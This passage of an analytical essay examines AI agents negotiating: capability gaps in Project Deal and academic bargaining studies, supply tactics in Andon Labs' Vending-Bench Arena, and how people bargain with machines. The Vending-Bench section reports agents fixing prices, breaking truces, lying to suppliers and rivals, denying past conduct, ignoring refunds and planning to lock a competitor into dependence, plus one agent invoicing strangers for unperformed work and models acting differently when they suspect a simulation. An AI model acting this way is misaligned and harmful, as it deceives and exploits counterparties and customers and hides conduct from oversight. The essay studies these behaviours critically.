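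The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The blogger dgallitelli reproduces the averages for all four pairings from Anthropic's technical appendix. The table's last column shows what the two same-item estimates would imply if their effects add up.

| Seller | Buyer | Deals | Average price | Difference from Opus–Opus | Difference implied for the same item |
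|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | 115 | $18.63 | – | – |
| Opus | Haiku | 93 | $24.18 | +$5.55 | +$2.45 |
| Haiku | Opus | 104 | $18.84 | +$0.21 | −$2.68 |
| Haiku | Haiku | 52 | $19.69 | +$1.06 | −$0.23 |

The gap of $5.55 is more than twice what the same-item estimate implies. Haiku buyers may have done unusually badly against Opus sellers, or they may just have bought more expensive items, since the average prices mix different goods. The third row supports the second explanation, because a weak seller facing a strong buyer should get the lowest price of all, yet the average there is slightly higher than between two Opus agents. The same-item estimates are therefore the better measure of what a weaker model costs its user.

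They also imply that two Haiku agents would settle within about 25 cents of the price two Opus agents would reach. Each side gains about $2.50 an item by upgrading, whatever the other side has, but if both upgrade, both pay for better models and the price barely changes. On price alone, this is a kind of prisoner's dilemma, though upgrading may still be worthwhile for the extra trades. The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* warns of such an arms race between shoppers and businesses, after Meta's Muse agent offered to phone its user's internet provider and ask for a lower bill.

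### Whether the losing side notices

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06, both almost exactly the midpoint. Participants were 0.2 points more satisfied with Opus's deals on a seven-point scale, but the difference could be due to chance.

Anthropic also asked people to rank the sets of purchases and sales that their agents had made in the four markets. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this well, but there are too few rankings to confirm or contradict it. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference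 to be statistically significant. A ranking also reflects which goods a person ended up with, and someone who got the lamp they wanted may not care about having paid $2 too much for it.

The loss would be even harder to see in an ordinary market, where a shopper with one agent sees only the deal it made. Anthropic's participants could compare four sets of results.

### Whether instructions can make up for a weaker model

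Some participants asked for friendly bargaining, and others told their agents to open low and negotiate hard. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Adjusting for the higher asking prices reduced the difference to about $1, which was not statistically significant.

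Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because participants chose their own instructions, while Anthropic assigned the models at random. The estimates for instructions are also imprecise. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more on average, with a p-value of 0.778, which implies a margin of error of nearly $4 either way. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers as much as using Opus did without the experiment detecting it.

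Instructions mattered in a competition run by MIT researchers, in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that met in more than 180,000 negotiations. According to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), agents designed to be warm did consistently better than cold and ruthless ones. One agent was told to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it made few deals and gained little overall. MIT Sloan describes the task as designing a prompt, so the contest rewarded strategies far more elaborate than a remark in a short interview. The overall winner analysed its objectives and set a walk-away point before it began to talk.

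The ruthless agent failed because equal rules protected its counterparts by letting them leave. This protection is weaker against an agent that takes a lot without provoking anyone. Another successful entry had instructions to act as a therapist and build rapport, then use whatever it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal.

A harness, a program built around a model to help it negotiate, can also narrow the gap between stronger and weaker models. *PieArena* tested models with and without one and found large gains for weaker models but only modest gains for the strongest. A user with a cheap model may therefore get more from a well-designed harness than from telling the model to be tough.

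### Weak buyers and weak sellers

Project Deal compared only two models from one company. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in bargaining over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model played both buyer and seller against all nine models, including itself. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. For each of 50 products, the researchers tried five budgets, ranging from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost.

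One experiment measured how much users lose when a weaker model bargains for them. It used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three older or smaller models as weak ones. The baseline was DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price | Average payment compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% more |
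| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% less |

Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers. This may be partly because the retail price caps what a buyer pays. Two strong agents settled only 6% below retail, so a weak buyer had only that 6% to lose, while a weak seller's price could fall to its cost or below.

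The last three rows compare what buyers paid, which is the seller's revenue, although Zhu and colleagues describe the difference as a loss of profit. The percentage fall in profit would be larger. If a product costs the seller $80 and equal agents would trade it for $100, a price 14% lower cuts the seller's profit from $20 to $6, a fall of 70%. The average payments are around $1.4 million, so they mostly reflect house prices, and the discounts are a better guide to ordinary goods.

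The comparison uses only the 39 negotiations that all seven pairings completed, so it leaves out the profit lost when agents fail to agree. An agent that bargains well can lose a lot this way. GPT-4o-mini made the most profit per sale but closed relatively few deals, and o3, the best at moving prices in either role, also reached agreement less often than average. GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models closed many deals at thin margins. GPT-4.1 did well enough on both margins and closing to earn about 13 times GPT-3.5's total profit as a seller.

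Size also mattered within a single family of models. The researchers tested six versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, against each other and against DeepSeek-R1. Larger versions tended to get bigger discounts as buyers and concede less as sellers. The pattern is less consistent across companies. Liang and Xu found that a model's provider could matter more than its general capability in supply-chain bargaining.

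### When greater capability becomes exploitation

These results don't show whether a more capable agent only takes a larger share or also increases the total to be divided. Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied both effects in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (ICML 2026), using more than 30 models in more than 5,000 games. There were three types of negotiation game: allocating items, bargaining over a treaty, and participatory budgeting, in which agents decide together which shared projects to fund. The researchers varied the models' capability, the number of agents (up to ten) and how much the agents' interests conflicted. They measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

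More capable agents raised the total gains and also took more from weaker ones, so a weaker agent can end up better or worse off when it faces a stronger one. Suppose two weak agents waste some of the possible gains and share $80 equally. A stronger model then replaces one of them and raises the total to $100. The remaining weak agent is better off only if the stronger one takes less than $60. If the stronger agent takes $65, for example, the weak agent gets $35 instead of its original $40, even though the total has grown.

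The paper therefore concludes that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In the second case, the weaker agent still gains $35 compared with having no agreement, but it does worse than it would against an equally capable one.

The paper also reports a crossover from fair to exploitative play. A Princeton senior thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), shows how to locate such a crossover by comparing each agent's result with a fair share. In the first two games, the fair share is the Nash split. In the budgeting game, it comes from Lindahl cost sharing, under which each agent pays for a project in proportion to what the project is worth to it. The stronger agent gets more than its fair share only past the crossover, where the excess tends to grow with capability.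 Zhang, Chen and colleagues place the crossover within the range of current models.

Treaty bargaining was more stable than the other two games when agents differed in capability, plausibly because a treaty can cover several issues and each side can give way where it cares least. An item that goes to one agent is lost to the other, so an unequal pair has less room to find terms that suit both. But in the thesis, the strongest signs of exploitation were in item allocation and in negotiating diplomatic accords, which appears to be an earlier form of the treaty game. Both findings could be true if the stronger side takes an excess share in treaties and that share grows little as the capability gap widens. The later paper covers more models, so its result deserves more weight, but the stability of treaties is not yet well established.

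*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that better models did not always do better when the agents' interests conflicted sharply. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably improve its results either. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on a one-shot bargaining task where two players can lose points by claiming the same things. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B earned more than the smaller GPT-oss-20B and produced better joint results, but setting the models to reason harder improved neither. A user who wants to avoid the weaker position may therefore need a better model, not just more reasoning from the one they have.

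### Worse than an equal deal, or worse than no deal?

In most of the measured cases, the weaker side still gained from the deal, but gained less. A Haiku buyer who paid $2.45 too much was still better off than with no deal if the item was worth the price to them. Participants in Project Deal were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service, which suggests that few felt harmed. This is weak evidence because the same people didn't notice the difference in prices. Still, Anthropic's results don't show that Haiku routinely made trades that left its users worse off.

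Zhu and colleagues did find such trades. The table shows how often some of their models broke the limits in their instructions.

| Model | Bought above its budget | Sold below its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The design made these errors more likely than in most markets. When the buyer's budget is 80% of the seller's cost, no price suits both sides, so any deal breaks at least one agent's limit. The agents should leave, and the weakest models were the worst at doing so. No buyer exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price.

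A sale below cost is a clear loss unless the seller would otherwise be stuck with the goods. A purchase over budget is harder to judge, because a budget may be the most an item is worth to the buyer or only the most the buyer can afford. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000. The agent agreed to pay $900, which is $100 below the normal price but $400 more than the buyer hoped to spend.

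Some buyers with generous budgets revealed them when the seller asked, despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller then aimed for that figure, and the buyer sometimes accepted a price above retail. Such a buyer would have done better to walk away if the product was available elsewhere at the retail price. DeepSeek's models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never made this mistake.

These worst outcomes mostly require the weaker agent to accept something it should have refused. A stronger opponent can exploit that mistake, as the sellers did when they learned a buyer's budget, but it cannot force a deal as a king can. A capable agent can also make a bad purchase because it lacks information. In Project Deal's real market, where every agent ran on Opus, one agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned.

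The models in these experiments are now old, but cheaper models still seem worse at recognising deals they should refuse. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* reports a test in which nine recent models shopped for presents. The listings always included an obvious fake, with perfect reviews and a price no more than a quarter of the usual one. Claude Opus bought the fake in none of its 360 trips, while Claude Haiku bought it in 216 (60%). No seller bargained with the models, so the test doesn't measure negotiating skill, but Haiku often made purchases that were worse than buying nothing, even without a stronger agent pushing it.

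## Supplying a competitor: the Vending-Bench Arena simulations

A stronger negotiator still has to persuade the other side, but an agent that holds stock its rival has run out of can also refuse to sell or set conditions on the sale. Agents have done both in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which language model agents run competing vending machines and may trade with one another.

### How the arena works

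The arena extends *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, often by having them run businesses. In *Vending-Bench 2*, one agent runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its site. It finds wholesalers online, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week.

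Andon Labs deliberately made the supply of goods unreliable. Some wholesalers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, deliveries can be late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. An agent that plans badly or is unlucky can end up with an empty vending machine.

In the arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location, and they can email, trade with and pay each other. They know the others are AI agents, but human names hide which model is which, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. They can also report one another to a management address. Every report received the same automatic reply and management never intervened, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

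Each agent is scored separately on its final bank balance and is in effect instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. According to the solo test's prompt, the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance at the end of one year".

No agent controls another at the start under these rules. An agent becomes dominant when it has spare stock and a rival's machine is empty. Its control would normally end with the rival's next delivery, because the rival can also order from wholesalers. To keep control longer, the dominant agent has to make the rival's other sources worse or its own terms more attractive.

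### From a markup to a condition

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, tested in February 2026, profited from a temporary shortage. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that it sold KitKats and Snickers to desperate competitors at a considerable markup. It also steered competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later. The steering could do more lasting damage than the markup, because a rival that pays its wholesaler more has a worse outside option and will also pay more to anyone else who offers it stock.

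Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists practices of the Claude models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, including using supply leverage to dictate the prices a competitor charged.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, tested in June, planned to make such leverage permanent by turning a competitor into a wholesale customer and then dictating that competitor's prices. In its reasoning, the model wrote of making a profit while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This is a single written plan, so it is weaker evidence than a completed deal. But it leaves little doubt about the motive, which researchers usually have to infer from an agent's offers.

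According to Inc. Russia, Claude Opus 5 began selling goods wholesale in July and offered competitors discounts only if they kept to retail prices that suited Opus. It threatened a price war if they refused. It also planned to install a second vending machine, although its job was to run one.

### What a condition adds to a high price

Charging a high price for scarce goods is a different kind of control from setting a condition on what the buyer does later. This example takes two numbers from one of the July games, in which drinks cost $1.50 a bottle and the agents discussed a minimum retail price of $2.15. The other numbers are invented.

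Suppose a rival has run out of a drink that the supplier has in storage but doesn't sell in its own machine. The rival can resell the drink for $2.15 and has no other source until its delivery arrives. The surplus is 65 cents a bottle, which the Nash split divides evenly at a price of about $1.83. If the supplier charges $2.05 instead, it keeps 55 cents and the rival gets 10. On 20 bottles, the supplier makes $11 and the rival $2, instead of $6.50 each.

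By the Nash benchmark, the supplier has exploited the rival by $4.50. But the rival is still $2 better off than it would be with an empty slot, and the supplier has no power over it once the delivery arrives.

When both machines sell the same drink, supplying the rival may not make sense. Each bottle the rival sells could be one the supplier would have sold itself at a profit of 65 cents. The supplier would then need to charge $2.15 to break even, which leaves the rival no profit. An agent that offers a direct competitor a discount probably expects some other gain, and control over the competitor's retail price is an obvious one.

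Suppose 100 customers each buy a drink from the cheaper of two vending machines, splitting evenly if the prices are the same. Both machines charge $2.00. The supplier, which runs one of the machines, pays $1.50 a bottle, while its rival pays a wholesaler $1.70. The supplier offers to sell the rival drinks at $1.60 if the rival charges customers at least $2.15.

| Arrangement | Supplier's profit | Rival's profit |
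|---|---|---|
| No deal, both charge $2.00 | $25.00 | $15.00 |
| Deal, both charge $2.15 | $37.50 | $27.50 |
| Deal, supplier charges $2.14 and rival $2.15 | $64.00 | $0 |

The rival has good reason to accept if it expects both machines to charge $2.15, since its profit would nearly double at the customers' expense. But the condition binds only the rival, so the supplier can cut its own price by a cent and take every sale.

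This doesn't show in the wholesale price of $1.60, which is exactly halfway between the supplier's cost and the price the rival would otherwise pay, and is therefore the Nash split of the gain from the deal. The buyer who paid $2.05 for scarce drinks ended up better off despite the much worse price. To judge a conditional discount, we need to compare the rival's total profit with what it would have earned without the deal.

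How long the rival stays in this position depends on its alternatives. If it can still buy at $1.70, it can give up the discount, charge $2.10 and win back all the customers, making a profit of $40 until the supplier responds. It loses this option if the supplier is its only source, so the kind of dependence Fable 5 planned would make a retail-price condition much harder to escape.

A supplier with lower costs can also make a believable threat. In this example, it could charge $1.69, which the rival can't match without a loss. The supplier would then earn $19, only $6 less than with no deal, while the rival would lose its whole $15. The supplier can also start and stop a price war as often as it likes, whereas the agent that threatened to empty the shared lake could do so only once and would badly hurt itself.

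### Broken truces

The July arena matched Opus 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents agreed on minimum prices and tried to divide the products among themselves, but these agreements often failed. Over six games, Opus broke 11 of them, Sol two and Kimi one.

Sol proposed the $2.15 minimum, arguing that it would be profitable for everyone. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus lowered its price to $2.14 the next day. Although Sol had broken the agreement first, it then complained to management and demanded that management intervene, fine Opus or disqualify it.

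A simple example shows why such a truce is fragile. Suppose two agents both pay $1.50 a bottle and split 100 customers a day, each of whom buys one bottle. Each agent earns $32.50 a day if both charge $2.15. An agent that cuts its price to $2.14 gets all the customers and earns $64 on the first day. When the other matches it, each earns $32, only 50 cents a day less than under the truce.

This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which tit-for-tat is a weak punishment. The victim needs a stronger response, such as a much deeper price cut or a refusal to sell stock to the other agent. A subordinate agent that buys its drinks from the truce-breaker may have neither option, because its supplier has lower costs and doesn't need its goods. In such a pair, only the subordinate risks much by breaking the truce.

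An agent that makes more agreements has more of them to break, so the count of 11 to two to one doesn't measure how reliable each model was. Opus proposed or joined price agreements in all six games. Better evidence of its bad faith is that, while negotiating minimum prices with the others, it was already planning to undercut them on the most profitable items.

These truces also hurt customers, whose losses don't count in the arena's scoring. An agent that breaks a promise to keep prices up cheats its rivals but gives customers a lower price, at least for a while.

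### Models that behaved better

Andon Labs found no use of these supply tactics by Claude Opus 4.8, which was released in May between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5. The model still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models, and it threatened agents that cut theirs. In one message it warned a competitor that it and a third agent had "far deeper reserves" and that the competitor "would bleed out first". It was using an advantage in cash, rather than stock, to control a rival's prices.

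Opus 4.8 also earned less. It finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the arena, and its solo average was too low for the top ten on the September leaderboard, where tenth place was $7,343. Andon Labs attribute the poor result mostly to ordinary mistakes:

- It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run.
- It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.
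- It often left its machine mostly empty.
- It priced Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price when sales stopped.

Only the second of these looks like a possible downside of honesty, since Opus 4.7 sometimes lied to suppliers about competing offers. Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where it acted as an agent, which fits with its falling for scams. One example was prompt injection, in which outside text contains instructions meant to hijack the model.

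Opus 4.8's good record is harder to interpret because it failed to keep its own machine full. It had little to sell to other agents, so it may have had few chances to exploit a rival's shortage.

GPT-5.5 is a better test of whether a well-behaved agent can compete. It never accepted an invitation to fix prices in the June arena games, and the prices it quoted to suppliers were real. It averaged $7,524 in the solo test and Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018, but both figures have a margin of more than $1,300 either way on the leaderboard. In the arena, GPT-5.5 finished ahead of three Claude models in turn.

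| Arena round in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 ahead of Opus 4.7 |
| May | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 ahead of Opus 4.8 |
| June | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 ahead of Fable 5 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 |
| September | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 |

The April result appears in Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman has a stake in the comparison, but Andon Labs later described GPT-5.5's conduct in similar terms. The July balances come from the Japanese news digest TechFeed. Opus 5's better-known score of $11,182 is from the solo test, although TechRepublic presents it as a competitive result.

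The agents that sought control over their rivals did not win these rounds. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent and lost to both opponents, while Opus 5 offered conditional discounts and came second. The agents differed in many other ways, so these two might have done even worse without their tactics. Fable 5 also earned less than Opus 4.7 in the solo test, where it had no rivals to control.

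Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers four arena games between three models newer than Opus 5. None of the three colluded, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times. Most of the misconduct Andon Labs describes targeted suppliers and customers, though Grok also lied to its rivals.

In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda, and the supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. Opus then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. The lie gave Opus the benefit of an outside option it didn't have. Andon Labs count a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

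GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it never paid for and won three of the four arena games. The larger GPT-6 Astra never lied, yet it had the highest solo score, $15,515. So neither the newest models nor the most profitable ones are consistently more ruthless.

### How far the instructions explain the conduct

A fair objection is that Opus 5 was playing the game it was given, since an agent told to maximise only its bank balance has been told to ignore everyone else's interests. Many people would bluff and break alliances in a board game but not at work.

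The instructions can't fully explain the behavior, because models with the same goal acted very differently. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 came out within two weeks of each other, and only Fable was found planning to lock in a dependent customer. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also pursued the highest balance and made a lot of money honestly.

One form of misconduct, ignoring refund requests, also gained Opus 5 little. Over the six July games, it paid its customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Sol's refunds came to about $109 a game, or 1.5% of its final balance. If Opus had paid as much, it would have finished second with about $6,900 instead of $7,000.

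This point is narrower than it may seem, because Sol was dishonest in other ways, such as breaking the $2.15 truce it had proposed. It also does not show that conditional supply was unprofitable. Running the same games with a rule against setting a customer's retail prices would test how much this behaviour depends on the instructions and how much of the profit comes from it.

### Agents that suspect a simulation

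The models often realise that they are in a simulation, and this affects what they do. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model might see a rival that depends on it as equally unreal, and its conduct would then tell us little about how it would treat an actual business.

But the same suspicion can make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because doing so was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs concluded that it generally declined unethical actions for fear of the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. An agent that holds back because it might be penalized in the simulation could act differently in a real market where it expects no penalty.

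Suspecting that it was in a simulation didn't remove all of Fable 5's limits, either. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. If it had thought that nothing in a simulation mattered, it would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculate that its limits depended on how easily someone could detect an action, not on how much harm the action would do. That would be worrying for supply control, because a conditional discount looks much like ordinary trade and so would be hard to detect.

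Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can. Some evidence from real businesses, rather than simulations, suggests that real stakes are not enough to restrain an agent. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. One, Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices, and the businesses earned nothing.

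Qwen's treatment of the strangers weakens the argument that a model told to make money will harm others only when they are simulated. It wasn't an abuse of control over supply, though, because the strangers did not depend on Qwen for anything.

### Few games and selected episodes

The arena results come from very few games: five for Fable 5, six for Opus 5 and four for the September models. Each game contains many decisions, but they are not independent, because a single early agreement or shortage can affect the rest of the year. The agents' conduct also depends on which other models are playing, so a model that looks peaceful against GPT-5.5 might behave differently against Opus 5.

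Andon Labs recognised this problem in the case of price-fixing. Fable 5 had started every cartel in its five games, so they ran 24 more games. They also checked whether Fable 5 colluded more only because it talked more. It sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but the share of its emails that tried to coordinate with competitors was also more than twice as high.

The evidence on supply control is more limited. It consists mostly of striking episodes that Andon Labs or journalists picked out of thousands of messages, such as the marked-up KitKats and the plan for a captive customer. These episodes show that a model can find the tactic without anyone suggesting it, but they can't show how often this happens or whether Opus 5 was more inclined to use it than Opus 4.6.

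A fairer comparison would repeatedly give each model a full storeroom and a rival whose machine is empty. Researchers could then record the model's asking price, any conditions it attaches to the sale, and what the rival earns afterwards. This would also give a model like Opus 4.8, which seldom had much stock to spare, a real opportunity to exploit a rival.

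## How people bargain with machines and with people labelled as machines

Most of the experiments so far put AI agents against each other or people against people. When a person plays a game with a machine, the machine may bargain differently from a person, and the person may also treat it differently because it is a machine. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied only this difference in treatment. People made every decision in their experiment, but the screen labelled some of them as AI.

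### A three-player game with false labels

The researchers analysed 2,234 participants from an American online panel, who played in groups of three. In each round, a group had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could settle the round by choosing the same division and holding it for ten seconds. The remaining player could join them or get nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of the round and steadily lost value, so delay reduced what everyone could earn. Groups kept the same members and labels for ten rounds.

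Players saw the others' labels but not their own, so those labelled AI had no reason to play like a machine. In groups with both labels, players labelled human earned an average of 87.9 pence a round and players labelled AI earned 72.5 pence, about 18% less.

The difference began with the opening offers. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they first offered 3.3 points to the human-labelled opponent and 2.4 to the AI-labelled one. Players who were labelled AI without knowing it offered 3.2 and 2.6.

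| In mixed groups | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the player was part of the agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average payoff in those rounds | 99.6p | 87.3p |

The AI-labelled players lost about 4.4 pence a round, or 29% of the earnings gap, by being left out of agreements. They lost another 10.6 pence, or 71%, by receiving smaller shares in the agreements they did join. The low opening offers probably led to these smaller shares. The offers are not a separate loss, because nobody earns anything from an offer until someone accepts it.

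AI-labelled players earned about 11.7 pence less even when all three players agreed. The rules help explain why a player would accept less, because once two players agree on a division, the third cannot veto it and must take the share offered or get nothing. The last player to join received about 2.6 points less than the first. However, AI-labelled players were no more likely to join last, and they still received about half a point less after the researchers controlled for joining order.

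### Why the label weakens a player's position

In a majority game, a player's power depends on whether the others want that player as a partner. If two players would rather settle with each other, the third can gain little by holding out, however skilled. When players labelled human faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI, 62.9% of their two-player agreements were with the human-labelled opponent. For players labelled AI in the same position, the figure was 52.8%, close to an even split.

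Labelling one player as an AI mostly moved money from that player to the other two. In groups where everyone was labelled human, each player earned 80.5 pence a round, for a total of about £2.42. Groups with one AI-labelled player earned about the same total, but that player got 65.9 pence and the other two got 88.2 pence each. If the all-human groups are the equal-powers benchmark, the AI-labelled player lost about 15 pence and each of the others gained about 8. When everyone was labelled AI, each player earned 76.8 pence, only about 4 pence less than in the all-human groups.

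Godazgar and colleagues leave open whether people offered less because they expected an AI to accept less or because they thought it deserved less. Expecting an AI to accept less has some basis, since GPT-4o would take $1 out of $100 in the ultimatum game. But the AI-labelled players were ordinary people, and ten rounds with the same partners did not clearly shrink the gap. Players who learn that holding out gets them excluded may start accepting low offers, which would seem to confirm what the others expected.

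Saying that the AI might represent someone also made little difference. Half of the groups read that AI players were autonomous agents, and the gap there was 16.0 pence. The other half read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI, and the gap was 14.8 pence. Mentioning a human client could still have a modest benefit, but the results give no reason to expect a large one. A person who sends an AI to negotiate could therefore lose money because of the label, even if the AI is just as skilled as they are.

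In an earlier experiment with the same rules, women earned less than men mainly because other players left them out of agreements. The AI-labelled players lost more from poor terms than from being left out, so a check on who took part in each agreement would miss most of their disadvantage. The evidence is weaker because about 1,000 people who joined a group are missing from the analysis, and the researchers do not report whether dropouts differed by label.

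### Bargaining with GPT-5.4

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) used a real machine, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in a laboratory at the University of Osaka. The 78 participants each played ten rounds of a game with 100 points to divide. Player 1 makes an offer. If Player 2 refuses, Player 2 makes a counteroffer, and if Player 1 refuses that, Player 1 makes a final offer. Each refusal multiplies Player 1's eventual points by 0.6 and Player 2's by 0.4.

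Delay therefore hurts Player 2 more. We can predict what selfish players would do by working backwards. In the last stage, Player 1 could demand all 100 points. To match that in the middle stage, Player 2 would have to offer 60 and would keep 40. Those 40 points are worth 16 to Player 2 at the start, so a selfish Player 1 would open by offering 16 and keep 84.

A third of the participants played against other people. Another third played against GPT-5.4, and nobody received its points. The rest also played against GPT-5.4, but its points could become part of another participant's pay.

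| | Against a person | Against an AI | Against an AI whose points may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers by people | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Share of the final payoff earned by people as Player 1 | 57.5% | 62.4% | 61.5% |

People offered the machine about 3.5 points less than they offered other people, and they were no more generous when someone else might receive its points. This fits the finding that having a human client did little to help AI-labelled players. But people were much more willing to accept the machine's offers when someone else might receive its points, probably because refusing could cost that person money.

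This result is a little uncertain because the instructions only hinted at the arrangement. Participants read that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, from which they could infer that the same was true for others. Most understood this, but many said afterwards that it had not strongly affected their decisions.

People accepted offers from the machine and from other people at similar rates, but GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 in 253 of its 260 opening offers. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a mildly unequal offer from a machine, not to an offer of 10. Participants reported less anger and disappointment with the machine than with human opponents, and fewer said they had refused unfair offers or retaliated against them. In the last five rounds, they were more likely to accept an unequal offer from the machine than from a person. Fu and colleagues suggest that people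 came to see another person's low offer as intentional, but not the machine's.

GPT-5.4 itself turned down low offers. In a separate test, the researchers showed it each possible opening offer 100 times. It accepted 24 points 30% of the time, 30 points 62% of the time and 38 points 98% of the time. When it refused, it usually proposed to keep 40 points for itself, which would be worth 16 after the delay. So refusing 30 points left it 14 points worse off even if its counteroffer was accepted.

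As the proposer, the model wrote that the other player would do better to accept any offer of 17 points or more, but as the responder it usually rejected offers of 24. A model can evidently state the right calculation in one role and not follow it in the other. If exploitation is measured against an equal split, this failure protected the model from being exploited.

### What a machine may do on someone's behalf

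People's judgements of a machine also depend on the role it plays. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked participants how socially appropriate various decisions would be if a person made them, or if a language model made them for that person. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion.

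In the first experiment, 1,153 British participants rated 11 ways to divide £10 in a dictator game. They thought an equal split was the most appropriate choice for both people and models. But when the recipient got £7 or less, they rated the same split lower if a model chose it than if a person did. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated giving £4 0.21 points lower for a model, and an equal split 0.20 points lower. Participants therefore seem to object partly to a model making this decision at all, not just to it being selfish.

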